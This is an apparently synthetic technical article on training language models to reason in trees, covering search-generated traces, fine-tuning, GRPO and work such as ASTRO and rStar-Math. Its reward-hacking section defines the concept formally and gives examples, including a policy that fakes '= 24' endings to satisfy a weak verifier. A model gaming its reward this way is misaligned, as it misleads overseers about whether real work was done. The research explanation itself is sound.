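# Training Language Models to Reason in Trees: Search Data, Fine-Tuning, Reinforcement Learning and Reward Hacking

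## What tree-structured reasoning is and how models are trained to produce it

In tree-structured reasoning, a language model tries more than one next step from the same point, drops the attempts that fail, and goes back to an earlier point to continue. The usual alternative is a chain, which runs step by step from the question to the answer without going back. Researchers first built trees around existing models, using a separate program to keep track of the branches. Later they began to train models on the trees, in some cases teaching the models to write out the trees themselves. Most of these experiments use small open-weight models on mathematics, puzzles and code, where a program can check the answer. Their results may not hold for larger models or for questions whose answers a program can't check.

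### One puzzle as a chain and as a tree

In the Game of 24, a player is given four numbers and must write an expression that uses each of them once and equals 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one chain reaches the solution in three steps: 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10; 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6; and 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation is a reasoning step, a short piece of text that moves the solution forward by one unit.

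A solver that makes two mistakes on the way produces a tree:

```
4  9  10  13
├─ 4 + 9 = 13      leaves 10 13 13    dead end
└─ 13 − 9 = 4      leaves 4 4 10
   ├─ 4 + 4 = 8    leaves 8 10        dead end
   └─ 10 − 4 = 6   leaves 4 6
      └─ 4 × 6 = 24                   solved
```

Every line is a node, which is a partial solution, and nodes with the same beginning share a branch. The first dead end is hard to spot because two steps remain after it, but no combination of 10, 13 and 13 gives 24. The second is easier to spot because only one operation is left for 8 and 10. Abandoning 8 and 10 and continuing from 4, 4 and 10 is called backtracking. A chain can't backtrack, so one that starts with 4 + 9 can no longer reach 24.

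The drawing leaves out nearly all the possible paths. Four numbers form six pairs, and four operations on each pair give 24 possible first steps, each followed by 12 possible second steps and then 4 possible last steps. That makes 1,152 paths, the figure *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives for Countdown, the same game with a target that changes from puzzle to puzzle. These games are popular test beds because a computer can check every path, so the experimenter knows for certain which branches can't reach the target. Nobody can list every branch of a mathematical proof this way, so the search has to guess which partial solutions are worth continuing.

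### Four things called tree reasoning

The literature uses the same words for four different arrangements, and a good result for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

The first is a program that searches over a model's outputs at answer time. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied such a program to GPT-4. The program asked GPT-4 for possible next equations, then asked it to rate whether the remaining numbers could reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the five best partial solutions at each level. On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain and 74% with the search. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step. When the experimenters sampled 100 chains per game and counted a success if any one of them was right, GPT-4 still solved only 49%.

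The search required many model calls, however. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 nodes per game with four calls each, or about 280 calls for one small puzzle. The search also left GPT-4 unchanged, so the gain lasted only while the search program was running. Researchers are still developing answer-time search. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) argue that randomly sampled branches tend to resemble one another, so they have a controller choose each branch from a list of named options, such as a rhetorical structure or a theme.

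Tree search can also run before training, to generate data. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this use from search at answer time, which serves a single question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training on search data changes the weights permanently. The usual algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree step by step and estimates each node's value from the results of completions sampled from it. Researchers then train a model on the best paths or on the scores of individual steps. A model trained only on the best paths may write linear chains of reasoning, with no sign in its answers that its training data came from a tree.

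In the third arrangement, the tree appears inside the model's own text. A trace is the whole reasoning text that a model writes before or with its answer, and linearization means turning a tree into one such sequence. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) describes a set of 500,000 linearized Countdown searches, generated with 12 hand-written search strategies, some of them deliberately poor. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in this format, for making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10, and marks both 13 and 7 as "No Solution". It returns to the start, fails again with 2 × 3 = 6, and then reaches the target through 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. A model trained on such text needs no outside program, because it writes the search from left to right as ordinary text. The drawback is that this text can be very long. With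 five starting numbers instead of four, a single search can fill 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write.

Some reasoning traces are tree-shaped even though the model was given no explicit tree to copy. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) presents a tool that converts ordinary long traces into trees. In these trees, a trace on a math problem gets deeper through repeated backtracking, while one on a coding problem branches into parallel attempts with no follow-up.

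The fourth arrangement is used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on questions and training favours its better answers. Normally the model writes each practice answer separately. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead started with six complete answers to a question, found the two tokens in each where the model had been least certain, and had the model write two new endings from each of those points. This gave 30 answers for roughly the computation needed to generate 16 separate ones. In the tests, the trained model wrote single chains. Across six mathematics and code benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.5% after training with tree sampling and 41.6% after training with separate sampling. However, each training update used 480 answers in the tree version and 256 in the other, so some of the 2.9-point difference may come from the extra training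 computation.

Methods of this fourth kind differ mainly in where they fork. *TreeRPO* (2025) splits the text into pieces of limited token length, a division the paper itself calls imprecise. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) forks between the steps of a tool-using agent, so branches with a shared beginning save both tokens and tool calls. The method in *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) writes several programs for one idea, so that it can score the idea and the code separately.

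### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to teach a model to write trees is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example texts token by token. Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Post-Training*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y is the example text with T tokens, θ is the model's weights, and P is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the example given everything before it. A token assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.61 and so changes the weights much more.

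The formula treats good and bad steps alike. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which writes SFT and several reinforcement learning methods as variants of one update rule, gives every token in SFT a weight of 1. On a linearized tree, SFT therefore trains the model to write "4 + 9 = 13" as much as to turn back from it, so the model may learn the mistake together with the correction. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) proposes a loss that trains the model on the sound part of the solution and on the decision to turn back, without training it to predict the wrong step in between.

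### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

A model trained by imitation can only be as good as its examples. Reinforcement learning instead has the model produce its own answers, then makes the better ones more probable. The model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible continuation. A rollout is one completion sampled from a given point to a final answer. A verifier, a program that checks the final answer, supplies the reward. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the verifier checked boxed answers to mathematics problems against the known results and ran code against test cases.

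DeepSeek first applied this method to a very large model without SFT, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "retry" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's traces. Word counts are a crude measure of backtracking, but this increase suggests that a correctness reward can encourage it without worked examples of trees.

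A bare reward of 1 or 0 is hard to learn from, because a right answer to an easy question carries little news. Training therefore uses the advantage, a measure of how much better an answer scored than some baseline. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy answers the same question several times and the group's average serves as the baseline. For answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

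$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the puzzle above and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. These advantages replace the constant weight of 1 in SFT, so training pushes up the probability of every token in the first answer and pushes down the probability of the tokens in the other three. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by shifting these probabilities, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

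The formula gives a correct answer a larger advantage when it is the only one in its group. If two of the four answers had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, a single correct answer gets 3.87. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. When all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. With G − 1 in place of G, the original four answers, of which one was right, get 1.5 and −0.5.

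A larger difficulty is that one number covers the whole answer. Suppose one of the wrong answers began with 13 − 9 = 4 and went wrong only at 4 + 4 = 8. Training still makes the correct first step less likely, along with the rest. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) lists this among the structural failures of GRPO and presents tree sampling as the natural remedy. If the policy writes several endings from the point where 4, 4 and 10 remain, the share that succeed is a score for the step that led there. Hou and colleagues compare this share with the success rates for the whole question and for the preceding step to obtain step-level advantages from the verifier alone.

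### Reward hacking

A verifier measures something close to what its designers want, and the two can come apart. Reward hacking means raising the training reward by behaviour that lowers what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let J₁ be the average total reward that a policy earns under the true reward, and J₂ the same quantity under the proxy, the reward actually used. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

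$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The two rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it never reverses the true order.

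The same test works for the puzzle. Suppose a verifier checks only for "= 24" at the end of a trace. A policy that solves half its puzzles and does not fake the rest scores 0.5, while a policy that always ends with an invented "4 × 6 = 24" scores 1 even if it solves none.

Careful design cannot rule out reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that choose at random with some probabilities, as language models do, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. For any other pair, some change in policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to practice, in which a proxy tracks the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy brings the true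 reward below that policy's level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict. For a language model, the obvious base policy is the model before reinforcement learning.

Even a verifier that checks answers correctly can reward bad reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that a verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a careful derivation. This is a serious problem when the aim is to train the reasoning. Failures of learned rewards can be easier to see. When DeepSeek trained with a model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

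### The pipeline

In a typical project, a search program first generates reasoning trees for many questions. Researchers linearize the trees into traces, filter out the faulty ones and fine-tune the model on the rest. They then apply reinforcement learning with a verifier, often adding rewards for structure, length or step quality. Finally, they check whether the answers improved and whether the trees contributed. Many projects skip or repeat stages. *DeepSeek-R1*, which used no search trees, went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice. The second round used about 600,000 filtered reasoning traces from the first.

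## Collecting reasoning trees by search and writing them out as text

To learn backtracking by imitation, a model needs texts in which a solver makes a mistake, turns back and then succeeds. Models without that training rarely write such texts. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found no backtracking when Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model for text and images, answered spatial questions about pictures. Researchers therefore use a search program to produce the mistakes and the corrections.

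### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS builds its tree in rounds, storing a visit count and an estimated success rate, called the value, for every step. In each round, it selects a promising place in the tree, adds new steps there, tests them and updates the stored numbers. *ASTRO* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the University of Washington, used a fairly standard version to produce training data.

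The round begins with selection. The program starts at the question and picks one step after another until it reaches a node with nothing below it. If it always took the step with the highest value, it would keep returning to the first branch that happened to do well. ASTRO uses a rule called PUCT, which comes from the Go program AlphaGo and adds a bonus for steps with few visits. From a partial solution S, the program takes the step a with the highest score:

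$$Q(S,a) + c \cdot P(a \mid S) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(S)}}{1 + N(S,a)}$$

Q is the value of the step, N(S) is the number of visits to the partial solution, and N(S, a) is the number of times the program has taken step a from there. P is the prior, the probability the model gives to the step. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts.

Suppose the program has visited a partial solution 16 times and c is 1. Step A has a value of 0.75, a prior of 0.2 and 9 visits, so it scores 0.75 + 0.2 × 4/10 = 0.83. Step B has a lower value of 0.5, but its prior is 0.6 and it has 2 visits, so it scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/3 = 1.30. The program explores B. If B's value stays at 0.5 and no other step scores higher, the program will choose B six times in a row before its bonus shrinks enough for A to score higher.

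The prior steers the search towards steps to which the model gives a high probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. This saves effort when the model's first guesses are good, but it makes steps with a low prior hard to reach. For example, an untried step at the same node with a value of 0 and a prior of 0.01 would score only 0.04. Some projects use an older rule, UCT, which leaves out the prior and sets the bonus to c√(ln N(S) / N(S, a)). With the numbers above, UCT gives A a score of 1.31 and B a score of 1.68. Its bonus grows without limit as the visit count approaches zero, so UCT tries every candidate at least once.

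The program then expands the node it has reached by asking the model for several possible next steps. The model writes multiple rollouts from each new step, and a verifier compares their final answers with the known answer. The share of correct answers is the new step's reward R. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, if 8 of 16 rollouts that start with 13 − 9 = 4 reach 24, that step gets a reward of 0.5.

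Finally, the program carries the result back up to the question. It adds one to the visit count of every step on the way and recalculates each value as a weighted average. If S′ is the partial solution after step a, the new value is

$$Q(S,a) = \frac{\sum_i Q(S',a_i)\,N(S',a_i) + R(S')}{\sum_i N(S',a_i) + 1}$$

The step's own reward counts once, and the value of each step below it counts once for each visit to that step. Suppose 13 − 9 = 4 has a reward of 0.5, and the program has followed it three times with 10 − 4 = 6, which has a value of 0.9, and once with 4 + 4 = 8, which has a value of 0. The value of 13 − 9 = 4 becomes (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.64, up from 0.5. Values typically rise like this because the search visits good continuations more often than bad ones. A step's value therefore comes to measure how well the model does from that point with some help from the search, which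 is usually better than it would do alone.

The designer also has to decide how much text makes up one step. Short steps allow more precise guidance but produce a wider tree that takes more compute to search, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In some systems, each node is a complete solution and the branches below it are attempts to rewrite that solution, so the tree has no unfinished solutions to return to.

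### What ASTRO's trees cost

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether search data could teach backtracking to a model that showed little sign of it. Earlier open projects had mostly started from models that already reflected on their answers before reinforcement learning, which made it hard to tell what the training had added. Kim's team chose Meta's Llama 3 family because it lacked this habit. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to run the searches and trained its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

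Each expansion produced 8 candidate steps with 16 rollouts each, or 128 rollouts per round. Over 32 rounds, one problem could take up to 4,096 rollouts, or fewer if some rounds ended at a finished answer and so added no new steps. For the roughly 20,700 problems that the project searched, the maximum is about 85 million rollouts, all by a 70-billion-parameter model.

Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts per problem as typical for mathematics. In rStar-Math, one of the systems behind that range, a "rollout" is a whole round of search that yields one solution. Counted this way, ASTRO's 32 rounds are within the typical range. Its heavy use of compute comes from the 128 complete answers it samples in each round to estimate the value of the new steps.

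About 14,000 of the trees contained at least one correct solution that passed a check of its reasoning. The yield was lower for harder problems, falling from 89% on the training problems of MATH, a standard collection of school competition problems, to 54% on problems from an online forum for competition mathematics. Even a search of this size therefore produces a training set that over-represents problems the searching model could already solve.

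### From tree to trace in ASTRO

A finished tree has many correct and wrong endings, and linearization joins the paths to a few of them into one text. ASTRO picks one correct ending and up to two wrong ones with different answers. It writes out the path from the question to the first wrong ending, then the path to each later ending, skipping steps already in the trace. The correct ending always comes last. In one example, the trace reaches a wrong answer at node 68, returns to node 16, the last node this path shares with the correct solution, and continues from there to the correct answer at node 96.

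The shared node is a safe place to return to because a correct solution continues from it, but the mistake may have come later. The wrong path can contain several sound steps after the fork, which the trace discards along with the bad one. ASTRO's method also has the solver finish every wrong attempt before turning back. In the Game of 24, a solver left with 8 and 10 would write a last line such as 8 + 10 = 18 before returning to 4, 4 and 10, even if the position already looked hopeless. The training traces therefore contain many examples of checking a finished answer but none of giving up halfway.

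The list of nodes is not yet readable text, so Llama 3.3 rewrites each step to follow smoothly from the text before it. Wherever the path jumps back, the program inserts a fixed question, "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?", and an expression of doubt. The model then adds a sentence that returns to the earlier step. If the two paths share only the original problem, the model instead writes that it is starting over.

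The program also inserts the fixed question between some steps with high values and after the final answer, followed by a remark that the solution seems correct so far. Without these cases, every check in the training data would lead to backtracking, and a model could learn that asking the question means the work is wrong, instead of learning to judge whether the work is correct.

The program that builds the traces uses the answer key to choose which verdict to insert at a jump, but the trained model has the harder task of producing the verdict from the text alone. In one of the paper's sample traces, on a problem about a woman's walking speed, the fine-tuned model makes an algebra mistake, gets 10.81 kilometres per hour and approves the result at the next check. It backtracks only after reaching a total time of 237.84 minutes, and then finds the right answer, 204.

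Linearization produced 105,000 traces, and Kim and colleagues selected about 36,100 of them for fine-tuning. Roughly 12,300 of these reach the answer without a return. The other 23,800 contain about 26,900 returns, a little over one each on average. About 30% of the returns go back to the question, so the new attempt keeps no steps from the old one. Traces with such returns are closer to a list of separate attempts than to a tree.

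### What the training achieved

Fine-tuning for one pass over the 36,100 traces took about 40 minutes on 64 H100 GPUs. The loss covered every token, including those in the wrong steps. Reinforcement learning took about ten days on 256 of the same GPUs. It used about 8,700 problems that the fine-tuned model solved between 1% and 75% of the time, with four answers per problem and a reward based only on correctness. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO that omitted the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

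For a comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama 3.1 on the same number of solutions from the same trees, using only solutions without reflection or backtracking. This copy then went through the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The scores are percentages of problems solved with a single answer:

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, before training | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
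| Fine-tuned on direct solutions | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| Fine-tuned on search traces | 69.6 | 51.9 | 16.3 or 13.3 |
| Direct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| Search traces, then reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

AMC, like AIME, is an American school competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems held out from MATH. The paper reports two different AIME scores for the model fine-tuned on search traces, both slightly below the comparison model's score.

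The full pipeline raised the three scores by 16.0, 26.9 and 20.0 percentage points. The comparison model, whose training text had no backtracking, improved by 14.0, 23.0 and 17.1 points, so most of the gain did not require backtracking. The search traces account for the remaining 2.0, 3.9 and 2.9 points. The 2.9 points on AIME amount to less than one of its 30 problems, although averaging over 16 answers per problem makes the score steadier than a single attempt would.

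Both models learned from solutions that the search had found, so this comparison isolates the effect of the backtracking text but can't show what the search contributed. Some of the improvement after fine-tuning may come from copying a stronger model, since Llama 3.3, which wrote the traces, scored 75.8, 57.5 and 26.7 on the three tests, well above the fine-tuned Llama 3.1. After reinforcement learning, however, the trained model scored higher than Llama 3.3.

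Length is another possible explanation. By the end of reinforcement learning, the model with search traces wrote about 6,000 tokens per training problem, while the comparison model wrote about 2,000. The experiment does not separate the benefit of backtracking from the benefit of writing more.

Kim and colleagues also found that backtracking increased during reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, the average number of backtracks per answer rose from 1.1 after fine-tuning to about five. Across checkpoints, the number of backtracks correlated with test scores at 0.82 to 0.85. Kim and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that backtracking helps, but backtracks, trace length and accuracy all increased during training, so they would be correlated even if backtracking contributed nothing. Trace length had almost the same correlation with test scores, 0.83 to 0.86.

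Returning to an earlier step does not always change the answer. In a sample trace from the final model, the model gets the wrong answer, 242, on a problem about a list of whole numbers. It then starts over, constructs the same list and gets 242 again, although ASTRO's linearization had deliberately kept repeated wrong answers out of the training data. The recipe also failed on Llama 3.3 itself, whose traces grew rapidly in length and whose test scores collapsed during training. ASTRO's positive result therefore comes from a single model.

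### Search guided by a learned scorer

ASTRO generates 16 complete answers to estimate the value of each new step. The alternative is to train a second model to predict a partial solution's value directly. This model can make systematic errors, but it greatly reduces the compute needed for each round of search.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, trained the scorer and the policy in alternation. Their scorer predicts progress as well as correctness. If v is the value of a partial solution after k steps, starting from v₀ = 0, then

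$$v_k = \max(v_{k-1} + w_k,\ 0), \qquad w_k = \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1}\,(1 - 2r_k)$$

Here m is the smallest number of further steps that lead to a correct answer in the tree, and r is 0 for a sound step and 1 for a bad one. In the three-step solution of the Game of 24, the correct steps have m = 2, 1 and 0, so the value rises from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A bad step leaves m unchanged, so taking 4 + 4 = 8 after the correct first step lowers the value from 1/3 to 1/9. Starting with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves the value at 0.

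These labels need no human annotator, because both m and r come from the finished tree. A step counts as sound if at least one path below it reaches the correct answer. A mistaken step can therefore pass if one of those paths gets there by luck, and a sound step fails if the search didn't find a correct path from it.

The policy trains only on complete paths with correct answers, while the scorer also trains on the wrong branches. In the next round, the improved policy and scorer search the same questions again and produce new data.

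Zhang and colleagues ran two such rounds with three small models, using mainly mathematics questions. Each model's average over three tests rose, but search data gave at most a modest advantage in mathematics. Llama 3 8B went from 20.8% to 34.3% on MATH, while two simpler methods that train on sampled chains reached 33.5% and 33.9%. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 29.3% to 31.1% after the first round, then dropped to 24.4% after the second. The third model, SciGLM, fell slightly on MATH in each round but improved on science questions.

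*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang et al., 2025) applied a similar cycle on a much larger scale, with 747,000 mathematics problems and four rounds of training. Each step in its trees consists of a sentence and a piece of Python code. The search program runs this code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the candidate step if the code fails. This removes some bad steps before the search builds on them, although code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing.

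In the first two rounds, the values come only from final answers. Each solution adds 1 to every step on its path if its answer is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. The program then divides each step's total by its number of visits. A step with 12 correct and 4 wrong solutions gets (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. From the third round on, a trained scorer supplies a starting value, which the search results then correct.

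The search produced 8 solutions per problem in the first round and 16 in later ones. In the last round, problems that remained unsolved got another 64 and, if necessary, 128. Over the four rounds, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90%, and from 21% to 81% in the hardest group. Guan and colleagues inspected 20 of the unsolved problems and found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them. More searching could not have helped with those, because a correct solution would have been marked wrong.

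Guan and colleagues also tested whether the search was worth the compute. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of solutions, all written by their third-round policy, with two correct solutions per problem. The model scored 72.4% on MATH after training on randomly sampled solutions, 73.4% after training on the best-scoring solutions out of 32 samples, and 78.4% after training on solutions from the search. On AIME 2024, it solved 3, 4 and 8 of the 30 problems, respectively. On AMC 2023, the search data did no better than the best of 32 samples.

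This is better evidence for search than the ASTRO comparison, because the baseline data came from plain sampling by the same policy. But the search also made many more attempts at the hardest problems and solved problems that sampling would probably have missed, so the gain may come partly from harder training problems rather than better steps.

rStar-Math's best-known result, 90.0% on MATH, also depends on search at answer time, which generates 64 solutions per question and uses the scorer to select among them. The trained policy alone reached 78.4%.

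### Depth-first search in puzzles

Searching puzzles with few possible moves requires neither rollouts nor a scorer. Depth-first search, one of the strategies behind the *Stream of Search* data for the game Countdown, always continues the newest partial solution and goes back one level when it runs out of options. An ordinary program can do this without calling a language model, so generating a large data set takes very little compute. Kim and colleagues mention a related approach, Searchformer, which trained a model to reproduce the steps of the classical search algorithm A* on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

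The labels in such data are exact. If depth-first search starts the Game of 24 with 4 + 9 = 13 and all 48 ways of continuing fail, that branch has no solution. In ASTRO's trees, 16 failed rollouts don't prove that a branch has no solution, because a seventeenth might succeed.

The drawback of a full search log is its length. It contains all 48 failures before it returns to the first choice, while an ASTRO trace contains at most two wrong attempts. A model trained on the log also learns to backtrack by a fixed rule, when the options are exhausted, so it does not have to judge whether a position looks promising. Hand-written strategies can skip unpromising branches, but only where someone can write a rule for recognizing them.

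### Joining branches with a fixed phrase

Sarch and colleagues applied the approach to questions about images, such as where to click on a web page. Each step in their trees is a thought tied to a point in the image. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, searches the tree. They then train a smaller model with 3 or 7 billion parameters, first on the traces and then with reinforcement learning.

For the web questions, the search runs for 20 rounds per question. Each round adds at most three steps with two rollouts each, so a question gets at most 120 rollouts. Sarch and colleagues estimate that the search takes 21 minutes per question. At that rate, 1,500 questions would take 525 hours one at a time, or a little over two days with the ten parallel processes they used. The method produced about 30,000 traces from 1,500 questions.

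Linearization is simpler here than in ASTRO. When a node has both correct and incorrect continuations, the program writes out the incorrect one, adds a fixed phrase such as "Wait, this seems off. Let's try something else." and appends the correct one, without using a model to rewrite the transition.

A sample trace shows the weakness of this shortcut. The task is to find the "Follow" button next to a person's name. The first attempt picks a location, checks for other buttons and ends with a statement of confidence. The fixed phrase comes next, although nothing before it reveals the mistake. The second attempt repeats the opening steps almost word for word and ends at a slightly different location. A model trained on this example can learn that doubt sometimes follows confidence, but not how to notice an error.

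The traces changed the trained model's behaviour. After reinforcement learning without them, a 3-billion-parameter model never backtracked on a sample of spatial questions. With the full pipeline, it backtracked an average of 0.47 times per answer. In a version whose steps had no image points attached, it backtracked only 0.02 times per answer, so including the backtracking phrase in the training data was not enough to establish the habit.

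The effect on accuracy is less certain. Sarch and colleagues replaced the search traces with the teacher's successful straight answers and repeated the reinforcement learning. On new questions similar to those used in training, the model scored 63.3% with straight answers and 62.9% with search traces. On BLINK, a test with unfamiliar questions, it scored 46.2% with straight answers and 48.5% with search traces. Sarch and colleagues call this a significant drop for the straight answers, but each score has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the two ranges overlap.

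Search helped the teacher find correct answers to learn from. On the spatial training questions, the teacher was right 61% of the time with a single answer. At least one of three samples was correct on 76% of the questions, and search reached a correct answer on 96%. But the search made far more than three attempts, and it used a verifier with the known answer to detect when it had succeeded.

### Noise in the value of a step

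All the values in these trees, apart from those in puzzles that a program can search completely, are estimates from a limited number of attempts. If the model succeeds from a step with probability p and the program samples M rollouts, the standard error of the estimated success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

With 16 rollouts and a true success rate of one half, the standard error is √(0.25/16) = 0.125. Such a step usually scores between 0.375 and 0.625, but about 8% of the time it looks clearly bad (0.25 or less) or clearly good (0.75 or more). The visual pipeline uses two rollouts per step, which raises the standard error to 0.35, and a quarter of steps with a true success rate of one half score zero.

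Errors of this size often reverse the order of two steps. If one step has a true success rate of 0.6 and another 0.5, then with 16 rollouts each the worse step scores higher about 23% of the time, and the two tie another 12%. Picking the top scorer from a larger group also biases its score upward. Among eight candidates that all have a true rate of 0.5, the highest scorer will average about 0.68 by chance. The selection rule then sends the search to that step first. Further visits correct the mistake only if the program has enough rounds left.

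Sampling error does the most harm on hard problems. If the model can finish from a correct step only 5% of the time, all 16 rollouts fail in 44% of cases, and the step gets the same score as one that never leads to a correct answer. The search then tends to move elsewhere, so the training data lose some of the difficult but correct solutions that make search worthwhile. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts, which in ASTRO would mean up to 16,384 for one problem. Estimates are more reliable for steps near the question, because they combine results from everything below them, while the estimate for a step deep in the tree may depend on a single visit.

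How much noise in the values damages the data depends on what a project uses them for. In ASTRO, the verifier decides which final answers are right, so noise can't make a trace end in a wrong answer. But if a flawed step scores high by chance, the trace can follow it with a remark that all seems correct, and the model then learns to approve a mistake. In rStar-Math, the values also determine which solutions train the policy and which examples train the scorer.

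Guan and colleagues concluded that the values they assigned to steps could separate good steps from bad ones but could not rank the good steps. They therefore trained the scorer on pairs of steps, to score a high-value step above a low-value one. Search guided by this scorer reached 89.4% on MATH, compared with 88.2% for a scorer trained to predict the values directly. The first version of the pairwise scorer, trained on trees with only 8 solutions per problem, was much weaker than the second. They attribute this to the small number of solutions, although different models also built the trees for the two versions.

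Sampling more rollouts would not remove every error, because a success rate measures how often the model reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step itself is correct. A wrong step can still get a high value if the model recovers by ignoring it or makes a second mistake that cancels the first.

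## Filtering the traces and fine-tuning on them

A tree search produces more text than a project can use, and much of it is wrong or repetitive. ASTRO, for example, fine-tuned on only about a third of its traces. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write whatever the filters leave in, so each filter changes what the model learns, sometimes in ways its designers did not intend.

### What each filter removes

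| Filter | What it removes | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | Traces with a wrong answer or none | Learns whatever led to right answers, including luck, and sees fewer hard problems |
| High step values | Traces with steps from which few rollouts succeeded | Prefers steps that the searching model could easily finish from |
| Length | Very short traces, very long ones, or both | A minimum teaches it to write out its work; a maximum teaches it to finish quickly |
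| Number of backtracks | Traces with too few or too many returns | Learns how often to abandon its work |
| Duplicates | Repeated questions and near-identical traces | Relies less on the most common patterns |
| Problem difficulty | Usually the easy problems | Practises long solutions, with few examples of when a short one will do |

A filter that requires a high value at every step would delete every trace in the tree data that contains a corrected mistake. In the Game of 24, for example, it would delete a trace that backtracks after the step 4 + 4 = 8, because that step has a value of zero. Developers who want to teach backtracking can apply the threshold only to the steps on the final path.

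The answer check usually removes the most traces. In *MMFineReason* (2026), a data set of questions about images, it removed roughly 20% of them, while requiring a template and at least 100 words removed about 1.2%. *ReThinker* (2026) describes more checks, including ones that discard traces whose reasoning contradicts the answer or that contain failed tool calls. The last check keeps bad calls out of the training data, but it also removes examples of recovering from them.

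It is unclear whether checking answers helps. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on training data for mathematics, code and science, typically fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples. None of the methods tested for verifying or filtering answers gave a significant improvement. Choosing harder questions, choosing questions that drew long responses, and sampling up to 16 answers per question all helped. A filter that keeps only one trace per question can therefore discard useful data.

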